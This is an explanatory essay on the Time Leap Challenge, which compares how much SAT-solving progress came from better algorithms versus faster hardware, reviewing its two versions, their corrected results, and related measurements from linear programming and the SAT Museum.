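# The Time Leap Challenge: Comparing Algorithmic and Hardware Progress in SAT Solving

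## The question and the design of the experiment

The Time Leap Challenge is an experiment to test whether better programs or faster computers did more to help solve hard logical problems over the past two decades. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran recent programs on a computer from 1999 and programs from around the year 2000 on a computer from 2019. They gave both sides the same 200 problems and counted how many each program solved. The results were close. In a revised version of the paper, dated February 2021, the best program on each side solved 105 problems.

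### SAT, backtracking and clause learning

The problems are instances of propositional satisfiability, or SAT. An instance is a formula made of variables that can each be true or false. The task is to find values that make the whole formula true, or to show that no such values exist, and a program that does this is a SAT solver. Solvers take formulas in a fixed shape, a list of clauses that must all hold at once. Each clause joins some variables or negated variables with "or". In this formula of four clauses, ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or":

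1. ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c
2. ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c
3. b ∨ ¬d ∨ e
4. b ∨ ¬d ∨ ¬e

Five variables allow only 32 combinations, so one could try them all. But every further variable doubles the number, and Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed in the 1970s that SAT is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for every SAT instance would also give fast methods for a huge class of other hard problems. Nobody has such a method, but solvers can still solve some very large instances. According to the lecture slides *Modern SAT Solving* (Fichte, 2026), the formulas in the first solver competition had at most 215 variables, and solvers now handle some with 15 to 20 million.

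In the early 1990s the dominant method was DPLL (the initials of Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland). A DPLL solver guesses a value for one variable, fills in whatever values that guess forces, and guesses again. When some clause can no longer hold, it returns to its latest guess and reverses it. Suppose it guesses that a is true, then d, then b. With a and b both true, clause 1 holds only if c is true and clause 2 only if c is false. That is a dead end, so the solver backtracks: it keeps a and d and makes b false. Now clauses 3 and 4 make opposite demands on e, so it goes back one guess further and makes d false. Then it tries b as true again and hits the same contradiction over c, which never had anything to do with d. Only after that does it make b false and find that all four clauses hold. (Full DPLL has a further shortcut, for variables that appear with only one sign, which would settle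 this toy formula at once.)

Conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL, differs at the first dead end, where the solver works out which guesses caused it. Clauses 1 and 2 are identical except for the sign of c, and c must be true or false, so together they imply ¬a ∨ ¬b. The solver adds this clause to the formula. It then jumps back past the guess about d, which played no part in the conflict, to the guess about a, and the new clause immediately forces b to be false. As long as the solver keeps that clause, it will not set both a and b to true again. This avoids one repeated dead end here, but in a formula with a million variables, the same small contradiction can recur under an enormous number of combinations of irrelevant guesses.

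The solver Grasp introduced clause learning in 1996, and Chaff made it fast on large formulas in 2001. Chaff's contributions were partly engineering: a lazy way of watching only two entries per clause, and a rule for guessing first the variables that appeared in recent conflicts. Fichte reproduces a page from a 2011 study by Katebi, Sakallah and Marques-Silva, who switched off one feature of a CDCL solver at a time to measure how much each contributed. With every feature on, the solver solved 9,068 instances. Clause learning accounted for 4,231 of these, the guessing rule for 2,136, the lazy watching for 659, and periodic restarts of the search for 415.

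SAT suits a comparison across decades because old and new solvers can read the same files. The second DIMACS challenge, a competition held in 1993, introduced a plain text format in which each clause is a row of signed integers, and solvers still use it. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) recounts that the field has also held competitive events every year since 2002. As a result, SAT has public records of which solvers were good when, as well as large collections of test formulas, and few other hard problems have both.

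### Where the idea came from

The idea of the time leap comes from Stiller's popular book about algorithms, *Planet der Algorithmen* (2015). He imagines two teams in 1990 that must solve the same integer linear program, a planning problem of finding the best whole-number quantities (of aircraft or crews, say) under linear constraints. Both teams may make a short trip to 2014. One brings back a laptop and runs the best 1990 method on it, while the other brings back the best 2014 method and runs it on its old machine. By Stiller's figures, the laptop makes the solution 6,500 times faster, roughly what Moore's law would give if processor power doubled a little more often than every two years. The new method makes it 870,000 times faster, more than 130 times the speedup from the laptop.

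Stiller tells this as a thought experiment. Robert Bixby, a developer of the commercial solvers CPLEX and Gurobi, had related measurements. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports that between 1988 and 2004, algorithms made linear programming 3,300 times faster and machines made it 1,600 times faster. Linear programming is an easier relative of Stiller's problem, without the whole-number requirement. To measure the gain from algorithms, Bixby compared old and new versions of CPLEX on one computer. In one example from *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015), the 1988 version took 29.8 days to solve a production planning model with about 1.6 million variables on a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4. The 2003 version took 59.1 seconds on the same machine.

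For mixed-integer programs, where some quantities must be whole numbers, Bixby ran successive versions of CPLEX on 1,852 real-world models and found a cumulative speed-up of 29,530 times between 1991 and 2007. Later improvements in Gurobi brought the total above 1.1 million. The slides end with the time-leap choice between running today's solver on a 1991 machine and running the 1991 solver on today's machine. Bixby chooses the first, which is faster by a factor of about 400.

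Those two numbers together imply a hardware gain of about 2,800. The 400 therefore looks like one estimated gain divided by another, not a measurement made on a 1991 computer. Dividing them assumes that a new solver gains as much on an old machine as on a new one, but a program tuned for large modern caches could lose part of its advantage on a processor that lacks them. Fichte and colleagues, who name Bixby alongside Stiller as an inspiration in their revised version, point out that these comparisons used a single computer, modern at the time. Their own contribution was to run tests on an old machine as well.

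### Two teams and four combinations

Old and new solvers on old and new hardware make four combinations.

| | Old solvers (1996–2003) | New solvers (2016–2019) |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer from 1999** | Starting point | Team SW |
| **Computer from 2019** | Team HW | Present-day standard |

Team SW runs new solvers on hardware from two decades earlier, and Team HW runs solvers from two decades earlier on new hardware. The contest is between these two teams, but the experimenters ran all four combinations of old and new solvers and hardware, so the results also show how much each change alone improves on the old solvers and old hardware. The score is the number of instances a solver finishes within a time limit, which can't be converted into the speed-up factors of Stiller and Bixby.

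Each team has three solvers. For Team SW, Fichte and colleagues chose MapleSat19 and CaDiCaL, the winner and runner-up of the 2019 SAT Race. They added the slightly older Glucose because it solved about ten more instances than Lingeling, which had won several earlier competitions, on their modern machine. Team HW included siege, from 2003, in both versions of the paper, but its other two solvers differed between versions.

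All the solvers on both teams learn clauses. The experimenters also tried three older solvers, Relsat, Satz and SATO, but left them out because the best of them solved fewer than 20 of the 200 instances even on new hardware. Excluding them makes the contest closer. It also means that the contest mostly measures two decades of refinement within CDCL and omits most of the jump from DPLL to CDCL, which was probably the largest single algorithmic advance in the field. The experimenters examined that jump in a side comparison, using solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style to represent the successive methods.

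### The machines

The experimenters wanted to use the oldest hardware that could still run current solvers and test sets. They collected computers from friends and colleagues, with processors from a 1998 Pentium II upwards, and chose among them mostly by software requirements. Debian 10, the Linux distribution they wanted, supports no Intel processor older than the Pentium II. A modern operating system and a SAT solver together need about 1 GB of memory, but the Pentium II's cache controller can use only 512 MB. They therefore chose a Pentium III from 1999, running at 467 MHz with 1.5 GB of memory. They also used a Sun machine from about 2000 as a point of reference, but left it out of the main comparison because some solvers existed only as programs compiled for other systems.

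The new computer has two Intel Xeon Silver 4112 processors and 128 GB of memory. The processor design dates from 2017, but the university bought the machine in 2019 for benchmarking. The experimenters also had a desktop with a newer processor. They chose the Xeon because its larger caches usually help SAT solvers and because they feared that months of constant load would overheat the desktop. In the 2020 version they ran the Xeon at its maximum of 3.00 GHz. For the revised version Fichte and colleagues fixed it at its base frequency of 2.60 GHz, since a processor at full speed may slow down when it gets hot, which makes results hard to reproduce. Even at 2.60 GHz, its clock is more than five times as fast as the Pentium's.

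### The 200 instances

The test formulas had to be hard enough to reveal differences between modern solvers and easy enough that a 1999 computer could solve some of them. The experimenters wanted between 100 and 300 formulas, because running more than ten solvers on several machines already meant months of computing time. They tried out the older formula collections with the solver Glucose on a modern cluster.

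DIMACS-2, a set of 241 instances from the 1993 challenge, was far too easy because Glucose finished almost all of them in under a second. SATLIB, a collection of more than 50,000 instances, was also too easy, with Glucose taking 0.36 seconds per instance on average, and it was heavily skewed towards random and handcrafted formulas. Many of the more recent instances from the 2002 to 2019 competitions were so large that the experimenters saw no way to transfer them to the old hardware and run them there.

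"The Time Leap Challenge" uses a benchmark set called set-asp-gauss, which has 200 instances. Its makers graded formulas from the 2009 and 2012 competitions by difficulty and sampled them along a bell curve. Glucose solved 189 of the instances, in an average of 86 seconds, and old solvers on modern hardware could still solve many. The set may favor Team SW, because developers have widely used it to tune their solvers, and any solver tuned on it is newer than those of Team HW.

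### The limits on each run

Each solver had 900 seconds per instance, which Fichte and colleagues describe as the default in SAT competitions. A solver that timed out on every instance would take 180,000 seconds, or 50 hours, to get through the set once.

Each solver could also use at most 512 MB of memory on both machines. Intel computers from around 2002 rarely had more, and raising the limit to 1 GB for some solvers made very little difference. The experimenters tested only sequential solvers, which run one search on one processor core, because the old hardware could not run many computations in parallel. Both rules restrict the new computer to a small part of its capacity, so the measured "hardware progress" leaves out any gains from using more memory or more cores.

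Both machines ran current system software. The Pentium had Debian 10 with the compiler gcc 8.3, and the Xeon had Linux Mint 19 with gcc 7.5. The experimenters thought it fair for new solvers to benefit from newer kernels and compilers. They also had little choice, because the download sites for 1990s Linux distributions have vanished and those systems have no drivers for a modern chipset. As a result, both teams benefited from two decades of progress in operating systems, and from progress in compilers wherever an old solver's source code had survived.

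### The search for old solvers

Old solvers were often hard to find. Around 2000, SAT researchers rarely used version control or public code repositories, and some kept their source code secret. Web addresses had passed to new owners, and pages had disappeared when their authors changed jobs. Fichte and colleagues write that the search "feels like digging through a burnt library". Siege's author had retired and the source code seems to be lost, but the compiled program still runs on a modern Linux system. A compiled copy of BerkMin, another strong solver, turned up in a backup of old experiments. Fichte and colleagues could not get it to work because it depended on a very old system library, and its authors did not answer their enquiry. Two colleagues, Dave Mitchell and João Marques-Silva, found source code on old disks and in old mailboxes.

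Even when Fichte and colleagues had the source code, they had to change the old programs before a modern compiler would accept them. The 64-bit builds often crashed or solved fewer instances, so they used 32-bit builds. The SAT Heritage project archives solvers from the competitions since 2002. In the summer of 2020, they found working copies there of BerkMin and its successor, Forklift, which they added to Team HW in the revised version.

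## The results in the 2020 version and the revised version

In the 2020 version, Team SW (new solvers, old computer) came out modestly ahead of Team HW (old solvers, new computer). In the revised version, the teams were almost tied. The table shows how many of the 200 instances each solver finished on each computer, with the two teams' scores in bold.

| | 2020 version: 1999 computer | 2020 version: 2019 computer | Revised: 1999 computer | Revised: 2019 computer |
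|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New solvers** | | | | |
| Glucose (2016) | **106** | 188 | **105** | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | **98** | 190 | **100** | 184 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | **77** | 195 | **72** | 187 |
| Average | **94** | 191 | **92** | 186 |
| Virtual best solver | **124** | 198 | **124** | 198 |
| **Old solvers** | | | | |
| siege, version 3 (2003) | 37 | **93** | 43 | **96** |
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | **76** | dropped | dropped |
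| zChaff (2001) | 48 | **71** | dropped | dropped |
| Forklift (2003) | not yet found | not yet found | 43 | **105** |
| Jerusat (2003) | not in team | not in team | 38 | **71** |
| Average | 53 | **80** | 41 | **91** |
| Virtual best solver | 87 | **124** | 53 | **134** |

The virtual best solver is an imaginary program that gets credit for every instance that at least one of the three real ones solved.

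In the revised version, the old solvers on the old computer solved 41 instances on average. New solvers on the old computer solved 92, and old solvers on the new computer solved 91. New solvers on the new computer solved 186, so either change alone gave about half of present-day performance.

### Wrong answers from the old solvers

For the 2020 version, Fichte and colleagues did not check whether the solvers' answers were correct, so a solver that finished in time scored a point whatever it reported. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The SAT Museum*, called the experiment "bogus", mainly for this reason. Their project restores old solvers and compares them with new ones on one modern machine.

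Biere and colleagues give the example of AProVE07-04, an unsatisfiable instance that zChaff reported as satisfiable within 0.1 seconds, without making a single guess. Grasp made the same mistake. In the data from the 2020 experiment, Biere and colleagues found nine contradictions between solvers on the new computer and seven on the old Sun machine. These counts exclude the instances that only zChaff solved, because there was no second answer to compare. Biere wrote CaDiCaL, one of Team SW's solvers, and the paper acknowledges that its authors have an interest in showing that newer solvers are better. But the revised version confirms the errors.

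Biere and colleagues traced the old solvers' errors to fixed limits in some programs' parsers (the part that reads in the formula) and to zChaff code that did not work properly on 64-bit systems. A solver that misreads its input may be working on a much easier formula, which it can finish quickly on any computer. This probably explains why, in the 2020 scores, Grasp solved 73 instances on the 1999 computer, about twice as many as siege, but only three more on a processor with more than six times the clock speed. When Biere and colleagues ran a patched Grasp on six sets of competition formulas, it came last or second to last among 24 solvers every time.

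In the revised version, Fichte and colleagues checked whether each solver gave the correct verdict. When a solver reports that a formula is satisfiable and supplies the values, this is easy to check by putting the values into the formula. A verdict of "unsatisfiable" is harder to check. Modern solvers can write out a proof for another program to verify, but the old ones cannot, so the check covers only their verdicts and not how they reached them.

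The check removed two of the three members of Team HW. Grasp had a parser bug that made its behavior unpredictable, and zChaff gave nine wrong answers. The revised version still lists zChaff's score on the new computer, outside the contest, but that score fell by nine, from 71 to 62. Compsat, a possible replacement, gave 17 wrong answers and bmsat gave eight, so Fichte and colleagues excluded both. They accepted Jerusat, whose only wrong answer came on a different computer, from 2013.

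The other replacement came from the SAT Heritage archive. In *SAT Heritage*, Audemard, Paulevé and Simon (2020) estimate that researchers have published more than a thousand solvers, some from the early 1990s. Their tool lets users build or run an archived solver with a single command. Fichte and colleagues extracted BerkMin and Forklift from the archive and ran them directly. They put only Forklift on the team because it solved 105 instances on the new computer, while BerkMin solved 88.

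Biere and colleagues argue that correcting the wrong answers makes Team SW look much better. With the original teams, it would have widened Team SW's lead, because every correction takes points away from Team HW. But the revised version also replaced the faulty solvers, and Forklift was so strong that Team HW's average rose from 80 to 91, nearly erasing the lead.

Biere and colleagues discuss only the 2020 version, though they mention that Fichte and colleagues had promised to address the errors in an extended version. The revised version largely answers the objection about these errors. In it, Fichte and colleagues thank Biere for comments on correctness and suggest repeating the experiment once repaired versions of the early solvers are public. *The SAT Museum POS'23 Artifact* (2023) now provides original source code with patches, so the experiment can be repeated.

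### How much the scores vary

Fichte and colleagues attribute the lower scores in the revised version to the new processor, which they now ran at its slower base frequency. This is consistent with the drops on the 2019 computer from 195 to 187 for MapleSat19 and from 190 to 184 for CaDiCaL, but not with siege's rise from 93 to 96.

It also can't explain the changes on the 1999 computer, whose clock stayed the same. On that computer, siege went from 37 to 43 solved instances and MapleSat19 from 77 to 72. Fichte and colleagues give no reason for these shifts. A solver's result on the same machine can change by five or six instances between two rounds of the experiment, so a lead of one or two means very little.

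### Which team won

According to both versions of the paper, Team SW "clearly wins" when one compares the teams' best, worst or average solvers. This fairly describes the 2020 scores, which were 106 to 93 for the best solver, 77 to 71 for the worst and about 94 to 80 on average. But in the revised version the scores are 105 to 105, 72 to 71 and about 92 to 91, so the best solvers tie and Team SW's other two leads are well within the variation between the two rounds.

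Fichte and colleagues also compare each solver on one team with each solver on the other, giving a point to whichever solved more instances. The 2020 version reports a result of 7–1 for Team SW, which is only eight points for nine pairings. MapleSat19 solved 77 instances, more than Grasp (76) and zChaff (71), but received one point instead of two, so the correct result is 8–1.

The revised version reports a score of 4–3, which again gives MapleSat19 one point too few, since it solved 72 instances and Jerusat solved 71. Glucose and Forklift tied at 105, so the correct result is 5–3 with one tie. The recount favors Team SW in both versions, but this method gives a lead of one instance the same weight as a lead of 34, so it is a poor measure when the scores are this close.

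The two teams' virtual best solvers tied at 124 instances in the 2020 version. That tie was unreliable, because a wrong answer from Grasp or zChaff could add an instance that no other member of Team HW had solved. In the revised version, with checked answers and the new line-up, Team HW won by 134 to 124. This ten-instance lead is the largest gap on any of the team measures in that version. Team HW's solvers seem to complement each other better than Team SW's. Together they solved 29 more instances than Forklift alone, while Team SW's three solved 19 more than Glucose alone.

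The revised text says in one place that Team HW's virtual best solver does better and in another that the two perform "equally well". The second statement was correct in 2020 and seems to be left over from that version. So does a sentence that says MapleSat19 solved 195 instances on the new computer, where the revised table has 187.

The result also depends on which solvers count as old. Fichte and colleagues tested a later version of siege, from 2004, outside the contest. In the revised version of the paper, it solved 116 instances on the 2019 computer, eleven more than any Team SW solver did on the 1999 computer. If the cut-off for old solvers had been one year later, Team HW would have had the best single solver. They left MiniSat out of the contest because it was the youngest of the older solvers. The 2008 version in their results solved 173 instances on the 2019 computer.

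### MapleSat19 on the old computer

MapleSat19, the SAT Race winner, was the best solver on the new computer in the 2020 version. On the old computer, it was the weakest member of Team SW in both versions. In the revised version, it solved 28 fewer instances than CaDiCaL and 33 fewer than Glucose, and two solvers from 2003 on the other team also beat it.

Fichte and colleagues write that they have no good explanation. They suspected memory use, since MapleSat19 keeps a short fingerprint of each learned clause even after deleting it, but they did not see the solver run out of memory on these instances. The 2019 version of Lingeling had a similar problem, solving 67 instances on the old computer and 178 on the new one. Like Lingeling, CaDiCaL keeps simplifying the formula during the search, yet it did well on the old machine, so that technique is probably not the cause. The remaining possible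 causes are data structures designed for large caches, the rules for learning clauses and restarting the search, and heavy tuning for modern hardware.

The scores of some intermediate solvers make tuning a plausible cause. On the 1999 computer, the 2008 MiniSat solved 83 instances, the 2011 Lingeling solved 80, and the 2013 Lingeling solved 85, all more than either MapleSat19 or the 2019 Lingeling. Some recent gains may therefore exist only on recent machines, a possibility that Bixby's estimate does not account for.

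### Solvers without clause learning

The side comparison uses three solvers by Knuth: a plain DPLL solver, a DPLL solver with look-ahead (it tests the consequences of possible guesses before choosing one) and a CDCL solver. A separate preprocessor can simplify the formula before the solver starts. Each cell shows the number of instances solved on the 1999 computer, followed by the number solved on the 2019 one.

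| Knuth's solver | 2020 version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| DPLL | 6 → 4 | 6 → 6 |
| DPLL with preprocessing | 4 → 45 | 12 → 12 |
| Look-ahead | 15 → 20 | 16 → 19 |
| Look-ahead with preprocessing | 8 → 15 | 16 → 23 |
| CDCL | 31 → 98 | 30 → 98 |
| CDCL with preprocessing | 31 → 104 | 36 → 111 |

In the 2020 version, Fichte and colleagues highlighted that DPLL with preprocessing solved 4 instances on the old computer and 45 on the new one. On the new computer, this older method solved more instances than the CDCL solver did on the old one (31), which suggested that better hardware could make up for the lack of clause learning. In the revised version, the same DPLL solver solved 12 instances on both computers, and Fichte and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that only solvers with clause learning benefit from new hardware.

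The revised version does not explain what happened to the 45. Nobody checked the answers in 2020, so some may have been wrong. Plain DPLL's 2020 scores are also strange, because it solved fewer instances on the much faster machine. The revised figures are more believable, and two other pre-CDCL solvers show the same pattern. SATO went from 17 instances to 19, and Satz from 7 to 9.

In the revised version, clause learning raised the score from 6 to 30 on the old computer and from 6 to 98 on the new one. Knuth's DPLL solver presumably ran much faster on the new computer, but it didn't finish any more of these formulas within 15 minutes, and the look-ahead solver finished only a few more. A benchmark with easier formulas might have shown a larger benefit from hardware.

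### What the authors concluded

The conclusions of the 2020 and revised versions are almost identical. Both report "no clear winner", with the teams performing in a similar range and Team SW having a slight advantage. From this, both conclude that algorithms have been at least as important for SAT solving as hardware. Their shared abstract includes only this last point, stating that algorithmic progress has had "at least as much impact" as hardware progress.

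The abstract's claim that algorithmic progress has had "at least as much impact" as hardware progress is reasonable for the 2020 scores, apart from the problem of unchecked answers. "About as much" would be more accurate for the revised scores, since the best solvers tie and the virtual best solvers favor hardware. Fichte and colleagues updated the teams and the numbers but did not change the abstract.

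Fichte and colleagues go much further in their 2023 article in *Communications of the ACM*, *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*. They ask whether hardware alone could explain progress in SAT solving, and describe the Time Leap Challenge as the experiment that addressed this question. They grant that better hardware makes old solvers faster, but conclude that "algorithmic progress dominates and drives today's SAT solving". They cite only the 2020 conference paper for the experiment, although the revised version was by then more than two years old.

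The experiment answers the paper's question. On the same 1999 computer, new solvers finished more than twice as many instances as old ones, so hardware can't explain all of the progress. But neither version supports the word "dominates". Even in the 2020 version the virtual best solvers tied, and in the revised version a new computer helped the old solvers about as much as two decades of new algorithms would have.

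## What the comparison can and cannot separate

One team ran new solvers on an old computer, and the other ran old solvers on a new computer. New solvers on the new computer solved far more instances than either team did, but the scores don't show how much of that extra gain came from algorithms and how much from hardware.

### Dividing the total gain

Fichte and colleagues report scores for all four combinations but don't divide the total gain between the two causes. The calculation below, which is not theirs, uses the average number of instances per solver from the revised version of their paper.

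| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer | Gain from new computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old solvers** | 41.3 | 90.7 | 49.3 |
| **New solvers** | 92.3 | 186.3 | 94.0 |
| **Gain from new solvers** | 51.0 | 95.7 | Both together: 145.0 |

New solvers alone add 51.0 solved instances and a new computer alone adds 49.3, for a total of 100.3. Both changes together add 145.0. The remaining 44.7 are gained only when new solvers run on a new computer.

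Each factor's share therefore depends on which one comes first. If the new solvers come first, algorithms get 51.0 instances and hardware gets 94.0, or 65% of the total. If the new computer comes first, hardware gets 49.3 and algorithms get 95.7, or 66%. Averaging the two orders gives 73.3 for algorithms and 71.7 for hardware. Economists call this average the Shapley value. It splits the joint gain equally by convention, so 73.3 and 71.7 are close only because the gains from each factor alone, 51.0 and 49.3, are close.

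Some of the gain plausibly comes from the combination of newer hardware and newer solvers. A modern processor can execute many more instructions than an older one in the time it takes to fetch data from memory, and Fichte and colleagues note that this particularly benefits solvers that keep simplifying the formula during the search.

But the figure of 44.7 is fragile, because the benchmark has only 200 instances and the new solvers on the new computer already solve nearly all of them. For the virtual best solvers, the four scores are 53, 124, 134 and 198. The separate gains of 71 and 81 add up to 152, but the total gain is 145, so the joint gain is minus 7. A positive joint gain would have required a score above 205, which is more than the number of instances in the benchmark.

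The averages also fit a model in which the two factors act independently and their effects multiply. New solvers multiply the old score by 2.23, and the new computer by 2.19. Together they would raise 41.3 to about 203, more instances than the benchmark contains. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require a harder benchmark.

### Instances solved and speedups

A gain of 49 instances doesn't measure how much faster the new computer is. Suppose a solver's running time grows as cⁿ, where n is the number of variables and c is a constant above 1. On a computer h times faster, the solver can handle d more variables in the same time, where cᵈ = h, so d = log(h)/log(c).

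A computer 20 times faster lets a solver handle 4 more variables if c is 2, 31 more if c is 1.1, and 301 more if c is 1.01. These gains are the same whether the solver could previously handle 50 variables or 5,000. A better algorithm can lower c, which helps much more. If a solver can run for a trillion steps and c is 1.1, it can handle 290 variables. A computer 20 times faster raises this to 321, while an algorithm that lowers c to 1.05 raises it to 566. Matching that algorithm through hardware alone would require a computer about 280 billion times faster.

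Real formulas don't follow a single curve like this, since their structure often matters more than their size. But exponential growth would explain why Knuth's plain DPLL solver finished six instances on both computers.

The number of extra instances also depends on which formulas the benchmark contains. If the new computer is 20 times faster, it adds exactly the formulas that an old solver needs between 15 minutes and 5 hours to solve on the old computer. Hardware therefore looks much more powerful on a benchmark with many such formulas than on one made up of trivial and hopeless ones. The set-asp-gauss benchmark contains mostly formulas of medium difficulty, so many of them are probably near the time limit. Very large speedups also add little to the score, because a solver gets one point for a formula whether it finishes in 14 minutes or in a millisecond.

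### Measured speedups in linear programming

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) measured running times instead of counting solved instances. It studied linear programs and mixed-integer linear programs, the planning problems in Bixby's and Stiller's comparisons.

"Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020" measured hardware progress by running the 2000 version of CPLEX on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern Intel i7. On 33 linear programs, the i7 was 21 times faster on average, ranging from 16 to nearly 47 times on single problems. A second test with a different solution method gave an average of 20. To measure algorithmic progress, the study ran commercial solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on the i7 and took the fastest time from each generation on each problem. The new solvers were about 9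 times faster on linear programs and about 50 times faster on mixed-integer programs. By these figures, hardware contributed more than algorithms to the speedup on linear programs, but less on mixed-integer programs.

The factor of 50 covers only the 105 of 339 mixed-integer problems that both generations could solve within 24 hours. For 149 of the 240 problems in the newest of the three collections, no old solver could finish within a day, even on the i7. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average for these. Koch and colleagues do not compute a speedup from such cases because it would depend on the time limit. Counting each unfinished run as ending at the limit would give a speedup on this collection of 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) similarly notes that a cap on search time made early solvers look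 relatively stronger on an older mixed-integer benchmark.

The factor of 50 also includes some hardware progress. The new solvers could use up to eight threads, while the old ones mostly ran on one. So Koch and colleagues count the benefit of extra cores as algorithmic progress, while the Time Leap Challenge leaves it out altogether.

In the mixed-integer programming data, a faster computer barely changes which problems are solvable. Only 14 problems took the old solvers between 2 and 24 hours, so a machine 12 times faster would have brought at most 14 more under two hours. In the Time Leap Challenge, a new computer more than doubled the old solvers' score. The choice of problems, rather than any difference between SAT and mixed-integer programming, may explain part of this contrast.

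Koch and colleagues also describe how hardware and algorithms can work against each other. Most new methods for mixed-integer programming try to shrink the search tree. In their tests, old solvers solved two problems without branching, and new solvers solved 25. New hardware mainly offers more cores, which help most when the search tree is large.

### What a tie would mean as a rate of progress

The revised SAT paper does not report how much faster its 2019 computer is than its older one. Koch and colleagues' factor of 20 is a plausible guess, because the two experiments had similar increases in top clock speed: 5.4 times from Koch and colleagues' Pentium III to their i7, and 5.6 times in the SAT experiment.

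If the SAT hardware gained a factor of 20, a tie suggests that new algorithms also contributed about a factor of 20 at this time limit. That is 4.3 doublings, so over 20 years, better algorithms would have halved the computation needed for the same result about every 4.6 years. If the solvers span only 16 years, the halving time is about 3.7 years. Koch and colleagues' factors over 20 years correspond to halving times of about 3.5 years for mixed-integer programs and 6.3 years for linear ones.

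The SAT figures are only illustrations, because they rest on a borrowed hardware factor and a tie at a single time limit. If the hardware factor were 40, the same tie over 20 years would imply a doubling time of 3.8 years instead of 4.6.

### Which team the design favors

The limits of one core and 512 MB of memory favor Team SW because they exclude much of the hardware progress made in 20 years. But the paper's test at 1 GB suggests that the memory limit mattered little, and an old solver could not have used several cores anyway.

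However, one could run three old solvers in parallel on the new computer and stop at the first answer. Team HW's virtual best solver, which represents this setup, solved 134 instances. The real number would be somewhat lower because programs that share a machine slow each other down. In one of Koch and colleagues' experiments, a single thread ran at half speed when the other seven were busy. The 1999 computer has only one core, so three solvers there would have to share the same 15 minutes. If the contest had allowed parallel runs, Team HW would probably have won clearly, with up to 134 instances against Glucose's 105.

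The computers are about 20 years apart, but the solvers in the revised version are only 13 to 16 years apart. This favors Team HW because algorithms had less time to improve, and the effect may be large. The first version of siege, which the paper dates to 2001, solved 85 instances on the new computer, 20 fewer than Glucose. If the cut-off for old solvers had been 2001, that would have been the best score among the old clause-learning solvers the experimenters kept on their list.

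Besides the advantage from developers' tuning, this benchmark may favor Team SW because the formulas are years newer than the old solvers. Koch and colleagues observe that people formulate optimization problems around what current solvers can do, so collections contain few problems of the kinds that solvers of the time handle badly. If SAT users do the same, formulas from 2012 suit the solvers of 2012 better than those of 2003.

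**Tuning for modern processors.** Tuning modern solvers for modern processors favors Team HW and may have hurt MapleSat19 on the Pentium III. Fichte and colleagues chose not to issue an open call for a rerun, because developers would then optimize modern solvers for old hardware and distort the comparison. Such a rerun would address the different but interesting question of how much of today's knowledge a 1999 computer could use.

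Team HW also lost some hardware progress, because the old solvers Siege and Forklift ran as compiled programs from 2003, which can't use newer processor instructions. Siege still gained a lot on the new computer, and Fichte and colleagues think this may be because it was designed with caches in mind.

Modern operating systems helped both teams, but newer compilers could not help siege and Forklift, which gives Team SW an advantage. It is probably small, since Koch and colleagues found that compilers had little overall effect in their own hardware tests.

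Nobody has measured these biases together, and they don't all point the same way, so there is no obvious way to correct the tie for them. The Time Leap Challenge says that hardware and algorithms "cannot be separated entirely" and that its conclusions might not hold for other formulas or solvers.

### Old and new solvers on one machine

Another way to study algorithmic progress is to run old and new solvers on the same modern computer. This removes differences in hardware but counts any joint gain from newer solvers and newer hardware as algorithmic, so it measures the equivalent of the 95.7 instances in the table above, not the 51.0.

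Biere and colleagues built the SAT Museum to answer a claim that SAT solving had seen no major performance breakthrough in nearly two decades. They attribute the claim to Karem Sakallah and João Marques-Silva, the creators of Grasp. The SAT Museum tests use processors from 2016 and allow 5,000 seconds and 127 GB of memory per formula. *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2024) gives exact scores on two sets of 400 competition formulas.

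| Solver | Solved, 2022 formulas | Solved, 2023 formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1997) | 7 | 15 |
| Chaff (2001) | 47 | 87 |
| siege (2003) | 56 | 81 |
| BerkMin (2003) | 77 | 62 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 190 | 141 |
| Glucose (2016) | 208 | 169 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 245 | 203 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 266 | 256 |
| Kissat, 2021 winner | 284 | 223 |

On the 2022 formulas, the best solver solved almost four times as many as BerkMin, which is strong evidence that solvers kept improving after 2003. Whether this refutes the claim depends on what counts as a breakthrough. More than half of the gain from BerkMin to Kissat came by 2008, and Biere and colleagues describe mostly slow yearly progress, with jumps every three to five years. They link one jump to preprocessing and a later one to a combination of several techniques.

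The museum's scores also show how much the ceiling affects the results of the Time Leap Challenge. Glucose, CaDiCaL and MapleSat19 finished within four instances of one another on the 2019 computer, but they differ by up to 58 on the museum's 2022 formulas.

The choice of formulas matters even more for the old solvers. BerkMin solved 40% of the 5,355 formulas in the competition's anniversary track, a much larger collection that draws on earlier years, but only 19% of the 2022 set. The 2021 Kissat solved 74% and 71%, respectively. Low scores also have causes other than slow search. Of siege's 344 failures on the 2022 formulas, 102 were not timeouts, so a faster computer might not have helped with those.

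Biere and colleagues acknowledge that developers test new solvers on formulas from past competitions. They point to similar progress on the 2011 set in reply to the objection that recent competitions select formulas that suit newer solvers. The concern returned with the 2023 results because several teams had submitted formulas that arguably suited their own techniques, and the 2024 slides raise the possibility of a large bias. As of February 2026, Biere and colleagues listed no later results on the museum's website.

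The AI Index (2021), an annual report from Stanford University, covers a shorter period. For the report, the computer scientist Lars Kotthoff ran the top, median and bottom-ranked solvers from each competition between 2016 and 2020 on the 400 main-track formulas from 2020, all on the same hardware. The best solvers hardly improved from 2016 to 2018 but improved greatly in 2019 and 2020. The median solver of 2019 was faster overall than any of the winners from 2016 to 2018. The older solvers may again have been at a disadvantage, since the formulas date from 2020.

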